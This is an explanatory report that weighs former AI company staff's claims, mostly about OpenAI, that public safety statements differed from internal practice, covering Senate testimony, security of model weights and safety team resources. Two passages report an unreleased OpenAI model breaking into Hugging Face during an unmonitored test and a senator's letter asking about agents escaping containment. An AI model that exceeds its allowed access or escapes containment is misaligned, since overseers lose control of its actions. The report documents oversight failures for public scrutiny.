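# Claims by former AI company staff that public safety statements did not match internal practice

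## What is alleged, and how can such a claim be checked?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These companies make many public statements about safety in policies, blog posts and testimony to legislatures. Since 2024, a number of former employees and board members, most of them from OpenAI, have said that some of these statements did not match what happened inside the companies.

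Outsiders find the dispute hard to judge because the companies hold most of the evidence. Current and former employees made this point in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, signed the letter and attached it to his evidence to the US Senate, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024). The signatories wrote that the companies had much non-public information about what their systems could do and how well their protective measures worked, but "only weak obligations" to share any of it with governments. A former employee's account is therefore often the first evidence to appear, and may be the only evidence for a while.

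### Promises, descriptions of practice and assurances

A public statement about safety can be a promise ("we will"), a description of practice ("we do") or an assurance ("it is safe"), and each can fail in a different way. All three appear in Sam Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), the written evidence OpenAI's chief executive gave to a Judiciary subcommittee.

Altman promised that OpenAI "will also be increasingly cautious" in creating and deploying more capable models. He gave no quantity or date, so it is difficult to say what would count as breaking the promise. By contrast, in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it kept that pledge.

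Altman's sentence that "prior to releasing each new version of our models, OpenAI conducts extensive testing" describes a practice. Because it covers "each" new version, one untested release would make it false, although "extensive" leaves some room for interpretation. Published policies contain similar statements. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that governs how it tests models for catastrophic risks, that "we do not deploy" models above a certain level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of internal safety leaders recommends whether the risks have been sufficiently minimized, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though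 it promised to say so publicly. A critic who alleges a breach will therefore do better to show that the company skipped a step than to argue that it misjudged the risk.

Assurances are the hardest statements to check. Altman told the senators that OpenAI makes "significant efforts to ensure safety is built into our systems at all levels". Read strictly, this describes only effort, and hardly any internal fact could contradict it. A year later, a spokesperson made a stronger claim in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald carried, citing OpenAI's record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". To refute that, someone would have to compare OpenAI's models with everyone else's on an agreed measure of safety.

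### What makes something a gap claim

In each claim, a former employee cites a company's public safety statement and says that what happened inside the company contradicted it. For example, Saunders told the Senate that OpenAI "publicly claims to take security seriously" while its internal security "was not prioritized".

The public statement and the internal practice have to concern the same thing, and critics do not always check that they do. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. OpenAI has acknowledged that it was not running its monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But when Altman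 told the Senate about testing and monitoring, he was describing what OpenAI does before a release, and OpenAI had not released this model. To use the episode as evidence that OpenAI's statements did not match its practice, a critic would need a different public statement that covered models still in development.

Much insider criticism does not allege that a company's public statements differed from its practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2024 that he put the chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Executives may think that figure is far too high, but a disagreement about the size of the risk does not imply that the company told the public anything false. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and resigned in October 2026, wrote that the company "has thrived by trial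 and error", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Altman had said something similar in 2023, that the company could not anticipate every abuse or failure and that learning from real-world use was "vital for creating safer AI systems". On this point the two men describe much the same practice but disagree about whether it is good enough.

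Complaints about priorities are harder to separate from claims of a gap between statements and practice. Rosie Campbell, another former employee, testified in 2026 that she had watched OpenAI become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Taken alone, that is a complaint about priorities. But Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures that it remains focused on this long-term mission". Together, the two statements form the beginning of a gap claim, though a weak one, because a company can sell more products and still argue that it is serving its mission.

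### How to weigh a claim

Before anyone investigates a claim that a company's internal practice did not match its public safety statements, readers can ask how specific the claim is, how much of it an outsider could verify, and how directly the former employee knew the facts.

Specificity is how far a claim names an event, a date, a person, a document or a rule that someone broke. Verifiability is how far a person outside the company could confirm or refute it with records, a second witness or a test. More specific claims are usually easier to verify, but not always. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Her account identifies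 a speaker, a subject and a rule, but it is harder to check because it concerns what one person said to another. The best evidence would be the legal department's records or its lawyers' recollections.

Access means how the witness learned about the events. Someone who took part in a decision is better placed to describe it than someone who read the minutes, who is better placed than someone who heard about it from colleagues. Seniority is only a rough guide to access, since an engineer may know more about a security hole than the chief executive does.

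The best-known criticism of OpenAI from a departing employee shows how these tests can give different results. Jan Leike was the company's head of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist. Both left in May 2024. When he left, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". A couple of days later, Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that he had long disagreed with the leadership about "core priorities" until they "reached a breaking point".

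Leike had excellent access to inside information, but his remark was not specific. He named no release, meeting, person or broken rule, and dated the problem only to "the past years". The remark is also hard to verify, because OpenAI could publish its whole safety budget and a list of every test it ran, and Leike could accept every figure and still hold his opinion. He did not compare the remark with any public statement, and his phrase "core priorities" suggests that he saw the dispute as one about priorities. A less quoted part of the thread is more useful. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and at times had to fight for computing power, as The Decoder recounted. Companies keep records of who gets computing power, and OpenAI had made a public promise about it in an announcement that Leike co-wrote.

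Kokotajlo's claim of June 2024 was more specific than the "shiny products" line because it named an event and a rule. He said that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had tested what some staff believed was GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without the required approval of a joint safety board. He had heard the story second-hand.

A vague claim may still be true, and its author may have reasons for being vague. A lack of detail is therefore a reason to withhold judgement, but a poor reason to conclude that nothing happened. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written on the day the open letter appeared, called the India story Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" and warned readers hoping for dramatic allegations that they would be disappointed. But it also passed on the signatories' explanation that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more.

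### Four labels for where a claim stands

Each factual claim in an allegation can be labelled as admitted by the company, corroborated by others, disputed or untested, depending on the other evidence. A long allegation may need several labels.

Microsoft at first denied that its tests in India had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed in 2026 that it had tested GPT-4 there, Madhyamam reported. Microsoft has therefore admitted the test, but the claim that it lacked approval needs separate evidence. Within days of Leike's remark about computing power, half a dozen people familiar with his team's work corroborated it, telling Fortune (2024) that the team never received the share OpenAI had promised.

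A claim is disputed when the company or another witness contradicts it, and it helps to identify exactly what they contradict. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), updated after the denial, noted that both sides agreed that senior staff within existing teams now handled biological and cyber risks. Much of the disagreement was about whether to call that change "disbanding" the team.

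Nearly every claim starts as "untested", meaning that nobody has yet produced a record, a second witness or a reply that bears on the point. A claim can remain untested for years.

### Bodies and policies that recur

OpenAI has set up and closed several safety teams, and the names are easy to confuse. The closing dates below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

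- The Superalignment team, founded in July 2023, worked on controlling AI more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024.
- The AGI Readiness team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, and ways to reduce them. It ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.
- The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release.
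- The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's published policy on testing models for catastrophic risks and on the safeguards it requires before release. Most of it dates from December 2023, and in August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting it.
- The Safety Advisory Group is the panel of OpenAI's safety leaders that makes recommendations under that framework.
- The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's published policy, which links stronger safeguards to more capable models.
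- A non-disparagement agreement is a contract term that forbids a departing employee to criticise the company.
- A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or examines its safety practices. METR and Apollo Research are two of the four that OpenAI named in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Who spoke, and in what form

The form of a claim affects how it can be tested. Witnesses in court risk a perjury charge and are questioned by the other side's lawyers, while people posting on X are not cross-examined. Several of the people below gave evidence in Musk v. Altman, the suit in which Elon Musk, who owns the competitor xAI, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Musk's lawyers called Campbell, who agreed under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better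 than xAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

- May 2024: Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, in a thread on X.
- June 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI governance researcher, in a newspaper interview and in the open letter he helped to organise.
- September 2024: William Saunders, former OpenAI engineer, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee.
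- January 2025: Steven Adler, former OpenAI safety researcher, in posts on X that Nolan (2025) reported.
- May 2026: Mira Murati, former chief technology officer of OpenAI, in a video deposition for Musk v. Altman.
- May 2026: Rosie Campbell, former member of the AGI Readiness team, in person at the same trial.
- May 2026: Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, former OpenAI board members, whose evidence the jury also heard, according to Fortune (2026); McCauley gave hers by video deposition.
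- June 2026: a former xAI engineer, in a California lawsuit described in Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.
- October 2026: David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, in an essay for The Atlantic.

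## What did former insiders tell the US Senate in September 2024?

On 17 September 2024, a former OpenAI board member and three former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta testified to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law about how those companies handle safety. The subcommittee's chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had announced the hearing five days earlier. In a press release that Public (2024) distributed, they said they wanted to explore guardrails for consumers and to hear about "firsthand experience in the industry".

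The hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six and found that most witnesses represented the technology industry and that senators often repeated the industry's hopes for AI without the witnesses' caveats. Hawley presented this last hearing as a corrective, saying that executives had made the subcommittee many promises and that "today we start to test those promises".

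### The witnesses and what they had seen

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), a lightly edited record of the session, shows that Blumenthal swore in all four witnesses. Lying under oath to Congress can lead to a perjury charge, as it can in court. But no lawyer for OpenAI, Google or Meta cross-examined the witnesses, and senators questioned them in five-minute rounds. *Oversight of AI* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official hearing page, lists no witness representing the companies under discussion.

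William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on the alignment team that later became the Superalignment team, and resigned in February 2024. Jan Leike managed him for much of that time. Saunders could speak firsthand about research and the company's internal systems, but not about anything that happened there after February.

*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) describes her two and a half years on the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI, from 2021 until November 2023. She also worked full-time at a Georgetown University research centre during that period. A director can ask management for information but sees little of the daily work.

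The other two witnesses had worked at Google and Meta. In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) wrote that she joined Google in 2016 and started its Ethical AI team, but she did not say when she left. By 2024 she worked for Hugging Face, though she testified in a personal capacity. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, Harris (2024) wrote that he worked at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, on the Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams.

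Blumenthal said during questioning that all four witnesses had left AI companies because of concerns about safety. Only Saunders gave that reason in his testimony. He said he had "lost faith" that OpenAI by itself would make responsible decisions about AGI.

### Saunders on theft, testing and resources

Saunders's most serious claim, in his written statement, was that for "long periods of time" OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" get around its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. When he read it aloud, he said "employees" instead of "engineers", which could mean a larger group.

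Saunders gave no dates. GPT-4 existed by 2022, when Microsoft tested it in India, and he left OpenAI in February 2024, so any weakness he knew about first-hand that exposed GPT-4 must fall in that period. He did not describe the weakness or say whether anyone had reported or exploited it, or whether OpenAI had fixed it. He also did not quote a public statement. He said only that OpenAI "publicly claims to take security seriously", which a company can say sincerely even if its systems have a serious weakness.

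He also warned of theft by "foreign adversaries" without explaining how they would get access. The people he said could have taken the models already worked for OpenAI, so a foreign government would have had to recruit one of them or take over an employee's account. With hundreds of possible targets, that is not far-fetched.

No senator asked him to fill these gaps. He came closest to doing so when Blumenthal asked about incentives. He said that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity", and that the company was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they made extra work for researchers or slowed them down. Other former staff could confirm or deny this explanation for the weakness, even if they knew nothing of the particular flaw.

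On testing, Saunders said OpenAI had "pioneered aspects of this testing" but had also "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He named no specific occasions. The only model he discussed on this point was o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days before. He said it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. o1 is a poor example of careless testing, since someone had evidently found the capability, and Saunders had left the company seven months earlier. He used it to argue that a less careful test might miss something similar in a later model.

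Saunders's spoken answers were more useful. He said OpenAI would tell customers that it would ship by a certain date, and the amount of safety work was then "determined after picking how quickly you want to ship" and was subject to office politics. Someone with access to the company's emails could check this for any release by comparing the date staff first promised it to customers with the date the safety testers received the model. Toner similarly wrote in her testimony that launch dates dictated "how much safety work can be crammed in beforehand" at "some companies", but she didn't name them, so her evidence gives Saunders only limited support.

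TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* combined Saunders's two claims, reporting that he said putting speed before rigor also left OpenAI vulnerable to theft. In his statement, "rigor" referred to tests for dangerous capabilities, and his complaint about access controls was separate.

Saunders's third claim was that the Superalignment team, to which he had belonged, no longer existed and that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". He did not say how much they had asked for, who had refused them or whether "resources" meant computing power, staff or both. He also did not mention OpenAI's public pledge of 20% of its computing power. Mentioning it would have made this a claim that the company's practice did not match its public statements. As a team member, he was well placed to know about the shortage,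 at least until he left in February. Leike and Sutskever resigned in May, so his account of why they left must rest partly on what they told him or wrote. This is nevertheless the best supported of his three main claims, because the people who spoke to Fortune that spring had already described the same shortage.

Blumenthal then read out part of Leike's resignation thread and asked whether the witnesses agreed with it. Saunders took Leike to mean that OpenAI was not ready for models that its own Preparedness Framework would class as high-risk, such as ones that could help novices make biological weapons. He said OpenAI would need security good enough to prevent theft before it built such models, and a defence against jailbreaking before it released them. Jailbreaking means talking a model into giving help that its developer has tried to block, and Saunders said every AI system at the time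 was vulnerable to it. He did not claim that OpenAI had already released such a model, so he was not alleging that it had broken its framework.

Saunders predicted that OpenAI would respond by saying "that they are improving", but he and other former employees doubted that it would be ready "in time". OpenAI had already been saying for weeks that it was improving. In July, five U.S. senators had asked the company, among other things, how it kept foreign adversaries from stealing its models and whether employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity. NDTV reported that OpenAI replied by pointing to a new safety and security committee that was reviewing its processes. Altman added on X that the company was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next major model.

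Saunders put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more, and said that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. This prediction shifts his argument from a claim that OpenAI had weak security in 2023, which later improvements could not refute, to one about whether the company will be ready in time. Someone who expected slower progress could accept all his facts about the company and still be much less worried.

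### Toner on AGI, and her answer about Altman

Toner's main claim was that the "biggest disconnect" between insiders and the public was over AGI. She wrote that people in public and policy discussions often dismiss human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while the companies treat it as a serious goal. Many staff think they could reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some think within one to three. Many of the same people think it could be extremely dangerous.

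This does not accuse anyone of a false statement. The companies say openly that they want to build AGI, and Toner's footnotes quote their leaders' public statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Even if senators thought such talk was marketing, the companies had not hidden their views.

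She came closer to an accusation when she called it "jarring" to compare how consequential the companies expect their technology to be with how seriously they approach its safety. But this contrasts what the companies believe with what they do. To argue that a company's public statements did not match its practice, a critic would also have to cite a statement, such as Altman's promise to be "increasingly cautious", and show that the company had not become more cautious.

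Toner also wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked for examples, she gave two that the press had already reported. She said Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. She also said OpenAI had launched GPT-4o, a model with a voice assistant, the day before a Google event, after people inside the company raised concerns that it could not fully carry out its safety commitments. Toner was a director during the India launch but had left the board before the GPT-4o launch, so her account of the second incident relied on what others had said.

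Hawley pressed her on Altman's honesty, quoting her earlier statement that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's "small number of formal safety processes". She replied that the Deployment Safety Board was one of the processes she had in mind. Giving the board inaccurate information is serious, but it is a different allegation from misleading the public.

Hawley then read the passage from Altman's 2023 testimony about extensive testing, external experts and independent audits, and asked Toner whether it was accurate in her experience. She answered: "I believe it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way. Yes."

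A sympathetic senator invited Toner, one of Altman's best-known critics, to call his testimony false, and she declined under oath. OpenAI could fairly cite that answer in its defence. But Toner immediately asked "how much is enough", who decides and what incentives drive them. She described safety teams that receive a product a couple of weeks before launch and are told to do what they can, though she said she was not referring to specific incidents at OpenAI. Testing that hurried might still pass as "extensive". Her answer suggests that this passage of Altman's testimony was too loosely worded for anyone to show that the company had broken it.

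She praised the idea of the Preparedness Framework, but said that people had raised concerns about how well OpenAI could comply with it, and that the company had reassigned the expert it hired to run the team. When asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast its research advanced, and that she had "serious concerns" if its most aggressive predictions were right.

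### Google, Meta and the lobbyists

Mitchell spoke mostly about careers. She wrote that Google gave promotions and raises to employees who could "launch" things, and rarely rewarded foresight because "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". She worked within this system by inventing model cards with colleagues. These are short documents that explain what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Teams could launch a model card, so the safety work would count. She told Blumenthal that people who concentrate on safety are promoted more slowly, so they are less likely to reach positions where they could change the company's norms.

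Harris had heard much the same at Facebook. An acquaintance told him he would never join a team like Civic Integrity himself, because success meant nothing happened, which would leave him with nothing to show at his performance review. The two accounts support each other as descriptions of the industry, and Google and Meta could test them by comparing promotion rates. Neither witness quoted a company promising to reward safety work, so they described a problem with incentives rather than a gap between public statements and practice.

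Mitchell challenged one specific public statement in a footnote. Google had written in an official blog post that PaLM, one of its language models, "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", and presented its ability to translate between the two as impressive for that reason. Mitchell wrote that she was "skeptical that this is true". Anyone with the training data could search it for such sentence pairs, but she did not claim to have seen that data. She based her doubt on her general knowledge of how carelessly companies document what they train on. In an appendix, she also denied that an AI system could translate English into Bengali "without ever having seen Bengali". This is a different claim, because a model can be trained on a lot of Bengali text that isn't paired with English translations. The blog post could therefore be true even if the popular impression it helped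 create was false.

Harris said that the two teams he had worked on at Meta no longer existed. He added that trust and safety teams across the industry had "shrunk dramatically" in two years, citing a report by the campaign group Free Press, but said TikTok was an exception and had been hiring. When Blumenthal said that such cuts contradicted the companies' stated commitment, Harris replied with a story he said was told at no fewer than two very large technology companies, in which regulators are a bear that eats the slowest runner, so a company need only stay ahead of one competitor. Blumenthal responded that "all of the tech companies" followed that strategy, which fits Leach's finding that senators tend to drop witnesses' caveats.

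Harris's evidence on lobbying came closer to alleging a gap between what companies said publicly and what they did. He attached quotations in favour of regulation from ten chief executives, including Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. He testified that lobbyists for companies and industry groups had persuaded California legislators at the last minute to make rules voluntary by changing "shall" to "may" in bills. The executives' public statements are well documented, but Harris named no bill, company or date for the lobbying. An outsider could find the changed words in published amendments, but would need legislators or their staff to say who had asked for them. The lobbying could also be consistent with the statements, since an executive can want regulation in general and dislike a particular bill. IBM's chief executive, one of the ten, had said he was in favour "as long as it is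 light touch".

The most easily checked allegation at the hearing concerned smaller companies and relied on public information. Harris said that several firms, including Stability AI and, he believed, Hugging Face, had signed public principles against the use of child sexual abuse material in AI. Stanford researchers had reported in December 2023 that the training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 contained such material. Harris said that Runway ML had removed its copy of the model from Hugging Face's website only a few weeks before the hearing, and that other copies were still there. Mitchell, who worked for Hugging Face, said she had not known and offered to follow up with him.

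### What the senators asked and what came of it

Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, lists seven senators who asked questions. Only Blumenthal and Hawley asked about events inside OpenAI. Dick Durbin asked whether the government had the expertise to regulate AI, and John Kennedy asked what a licence for AI developers would achieve. Amy Klobuchar asked about journalism and faked election videos. Marsha Blackburn raised Meta's use of its users' posts to train models. Alex Padilla asked about new agreements for OpenAI and Anthropic to share models with the AI Safety Institute. Mitchell said such independent tests could hold companies to their public statements. Toner warned that outsiders would struggle to judge the results because she expected much of the testing to be done in private.

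When Blumenthal asked about whistleblowers in his last round of questions, Saunders said that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement and keep it secret, or lose all their equity in the company. This was his most precise allegation, and a signed copy of the agreement would be enough to prove it.

The companies did not reply at the hearing, and TechTarget's report quoted no response from them. Executives from Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee the next day, but that session was about foreign interference in elections, according to Hendrix's transcript.

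In an August 2024 letter to Altman, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, had already cited a "discrepancy between your public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions" and asked about the company's protections for whistleblowers.

In May 2025, eight months after the hearing, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. MeriTalk listed Hawley, Blackburn and Klobuchar, who had all questioned the witnesses, among its co-sponsors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups later wrote in support of the bill. But LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, showed no action on the bill since its referral to a committee the day after Grassley announced it.

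Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman two years after the hearing, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He asked for a list of every incident in which the company's AI agents had escaped containment, and for the date its safety and security committee had learned of the breaches. He also asked whether OpenAI had withheld information from METR and Redwood, the outside groups that examined the episode. In 2024, nobody had asked Saunders for comparable details about the vulnerabilities he described.

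### The claims rated

The ratings below apply to the claims as the witnesses made them at the hearing. Verifiability is lower when only the company holds the records.

| Claim | Specificity | Verifiability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders: hundreds of staff could have stolen GPT-4 | Medium | Medium | OpenAI's security records; other engineers |
| Saunders: OpenAI put deployment before rigor | Low | Low | Release and testing dates, once someone names a model |
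| Saunders: Superalignment lacked resources | Medium | Medium | Records of computing power; former team members |
| Saunders, in questions: leavers had to sign a secret non-disparagement agreement or lose equity | High | High | A copy of the agreement |
| Toner: insiders take AGI more seriously than the public does | Low | Medium | Surveys of staff and the public |
| Toner, in questions: Microsoft launched GPT-4 in India without approval | High | Medium | The safety board's records |
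| Toner, in questions: staff doubted that OpenAI could meet its safety commitments for GPT-4o | Medium | Medium | Testing records; staff who raised concerns |
| Mitchell: Google rewarded launches over foresight | Medium | Medium | Promotion criteria and rates |
| Mitchell: Google's statement about PaLM and Bengali is doubtful | High | Medium | A search of the training data |
| Harris: two Meta safety teams no longer exist | High | High | Company announcements; former staff |
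| Harris: lobbyists turned "shall" into "may" | Low | Medium | Successive drafts of bills; legislators' staff |

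## Was OpenAI's security weaker than it told the public?

In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files and has enough hardware can run the model. Saunders was talking about this kind of theft when he told the Senate that hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4.

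A company can easily keep a promise to invest in security, and spend a great deal, yet still leave a serious weakness. OpenAI's 2024 statements are easier for critics to challenge because they described practices it said were already in place. On 21 May, for an international AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) published a list of ten safety practices. It said it restricted access to its training environments and to "high-value algorithmic secrets on a need-to-know basis", tested its defences with simulated attacks and ran a bounty programme for people who found bugs.

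Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described how the company protected the weights themselves. Staff needed approval from more than one person to access the storage that held the weights, and their permission expired after a set period. The research systems could send traffic only to approved internet destinations. An unnamed outside consultancy had tested the defences. The company wrote that its access rules reduced the risk of "unauthorized internal access", the risk that Saunders described to senators that September.

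Saunders's claim does not contradict either post. He left in February 2024, and both posts describe OpenAI's practice in the spring of that year. OpenAI did not say when it had introduced the approval system, so it may have fixed the weakness he knew about before it published the posts. He also said that engineers could get around the access controls, so some controls existed. His evidence would show a gap between OpenAI's public statements and its practice only if the weakness was still there in May 2024, or if it made an earlier public statement false. The consultancy's findings and the launch date of the approval system would help establish whether there was a gap.

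OpenAI also qualified its public statements about security. It wrote in June that it was sometimes "vital to allow exceptions" to its controls, provided that other safeguards compensated. In the May post, it said it would need to improve its security to become "resilient to sophisticated state actor attacks". A reader could fairly take that as an admission that OpenAI could not yet reliably keep out a capable foreign intelligence service.

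### The break-in that OpenAI did not announce

By then OpenAI had had a break-in that it had not disclosed to the public. Early in 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, citing two anonymous people who knew about the incident. The Star also ran the story, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

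According to them, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models, so the break-in is not evidence that anyone could have stolen the weights. The hacker took information about how OpenAI designs its models. That might save a competitor some time, but the competitor would still have to train its own model.

OpenAI executives told staff about the hack at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to another country's government, so they saw no threat to national security, and the company did not report the hack to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

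These reasons explain why OpenAI may have felt no duty to notify anyone, but they do not show that the incident was of no public interest. Altman gave the Senate his written testimony on safety the month after that meeting, and the senators deciding how far to trust the company did not know about the break-in. Leaving it out did not make any sentence in his testimony false, but it meant that outsiders judged OpenAI's security for more than a year without a fact that its employees had. The Times quoted a spokesperson and the head of security at OpenAI, and its story contains no denial from either.

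Fortune (2024) covered the break-in together with a flaw in one of OpenAI's apps, which the company fixed by encrypting users' conversations. The flaw affected users' privacy and did not involve model weights.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and his dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an early member of the Superalignment team, was the first former employee to say publicly that OpenAI had left its model weights open to theft. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in an internal memo the year before, he had described the company's security as "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or the most important algorithmic secrets. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, and most of them called it helpful.

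A few weeks later, he said, there was a "major security incident", and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. Human resources gave him a formal warning. By his account, someone there also told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. He conceded he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

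OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said a company lawyer had questioned him beforehand about how much security AGI would need, whether the government should be involved in it, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. The lawyer also asked what he had done in November 2023, when most of the staff signed a letter protesting the board's removal of Altman and he did not.

The company told employees that it had dismissed him for leaking. He said that he had sent the supposed leak, a brainstorming document about safety and security, to three outside researchers for comments. He also said that colleagues did this all the time and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He thought this was absurd, since OpenAI had publicly given the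 Superalignment project a four-year horizon in July 2023. The company also accused him of not being forthcoming, because he had not at first remembered who had received the document, and it objected to his discussing policy with outsiders.

He said the company also told him that he would have received only a warning for the leak if he had not already had one over the security memo. OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked about this for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

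The reason for the dismissal is therefore disputed, and his personnel file would probably settle it. Bourgeois's statement, as the Times quoted it, did not address whether he had been warned for going to the board. OpenAI may have objected to how he raised his concerns rather than to the concerns themselves, in which case each side could believe its own account.

Neither version shows whether the memo was right. OpenAI could have dismissed him for a real leak while its security was poor, or punished him for an exaggerated memo. The memo and any questions the board asked management after reading it would be better evidence. Toner sat on the board until November 2023 and might know, but no senator asked her about it at the hearing.

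The Times connected the memo with the break-in of early 2023 and took his podcast remark as a reference to that break-in, but the dates do not fit well. He said that OpenAI fired him just before his "cliff", when an employee's first shares vest, usually a year after joining. If his cliff was the usual one, he joined in about April 2023 at the earliest. By then the break-in had happened and executives were telling staff about it, yet he said that he wrote the memo some weeks before the incident. He may have misremembered the order, or he may have meant a different incident.

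Aschenbrenner's account supports Saunders's later Senate testimony on the broad claim that OpenAI neglected security. Aschenbrenner said managers told him security was "our number one priority" but did not prioritise it when it required serious resources or trade-offs. He also said he put his view in writing before he fell out with the company. The two men worked on the same team, though, so they may have influenced each other. Aschenbrenner was also writing about foreign actors, while Saunders's most specific claim was that OpenAI's own engineers could get around the access controls. No other witness has confirmed that claim, and it remains untested.

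He had reason to speak freely, having refused to sign an exit agreement and so given up equity worth close to a million dollars. He also had reason to be dramatic. Within two months of leaving OpenAI he had published a widely read manifesto on the future of AI, which he later used as the investment thesis for a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025). But the memo predated both.

### How OpenAI replied and what it changed

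Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had "started investing in security years before ChatGPT". He defended hiring talented people from around the world but acknowledged that "it comes with some risks". That comes close to conceding that an employee might steal from the company, but he did not say whether its access controls had ever been as weak as Saunders claimed.

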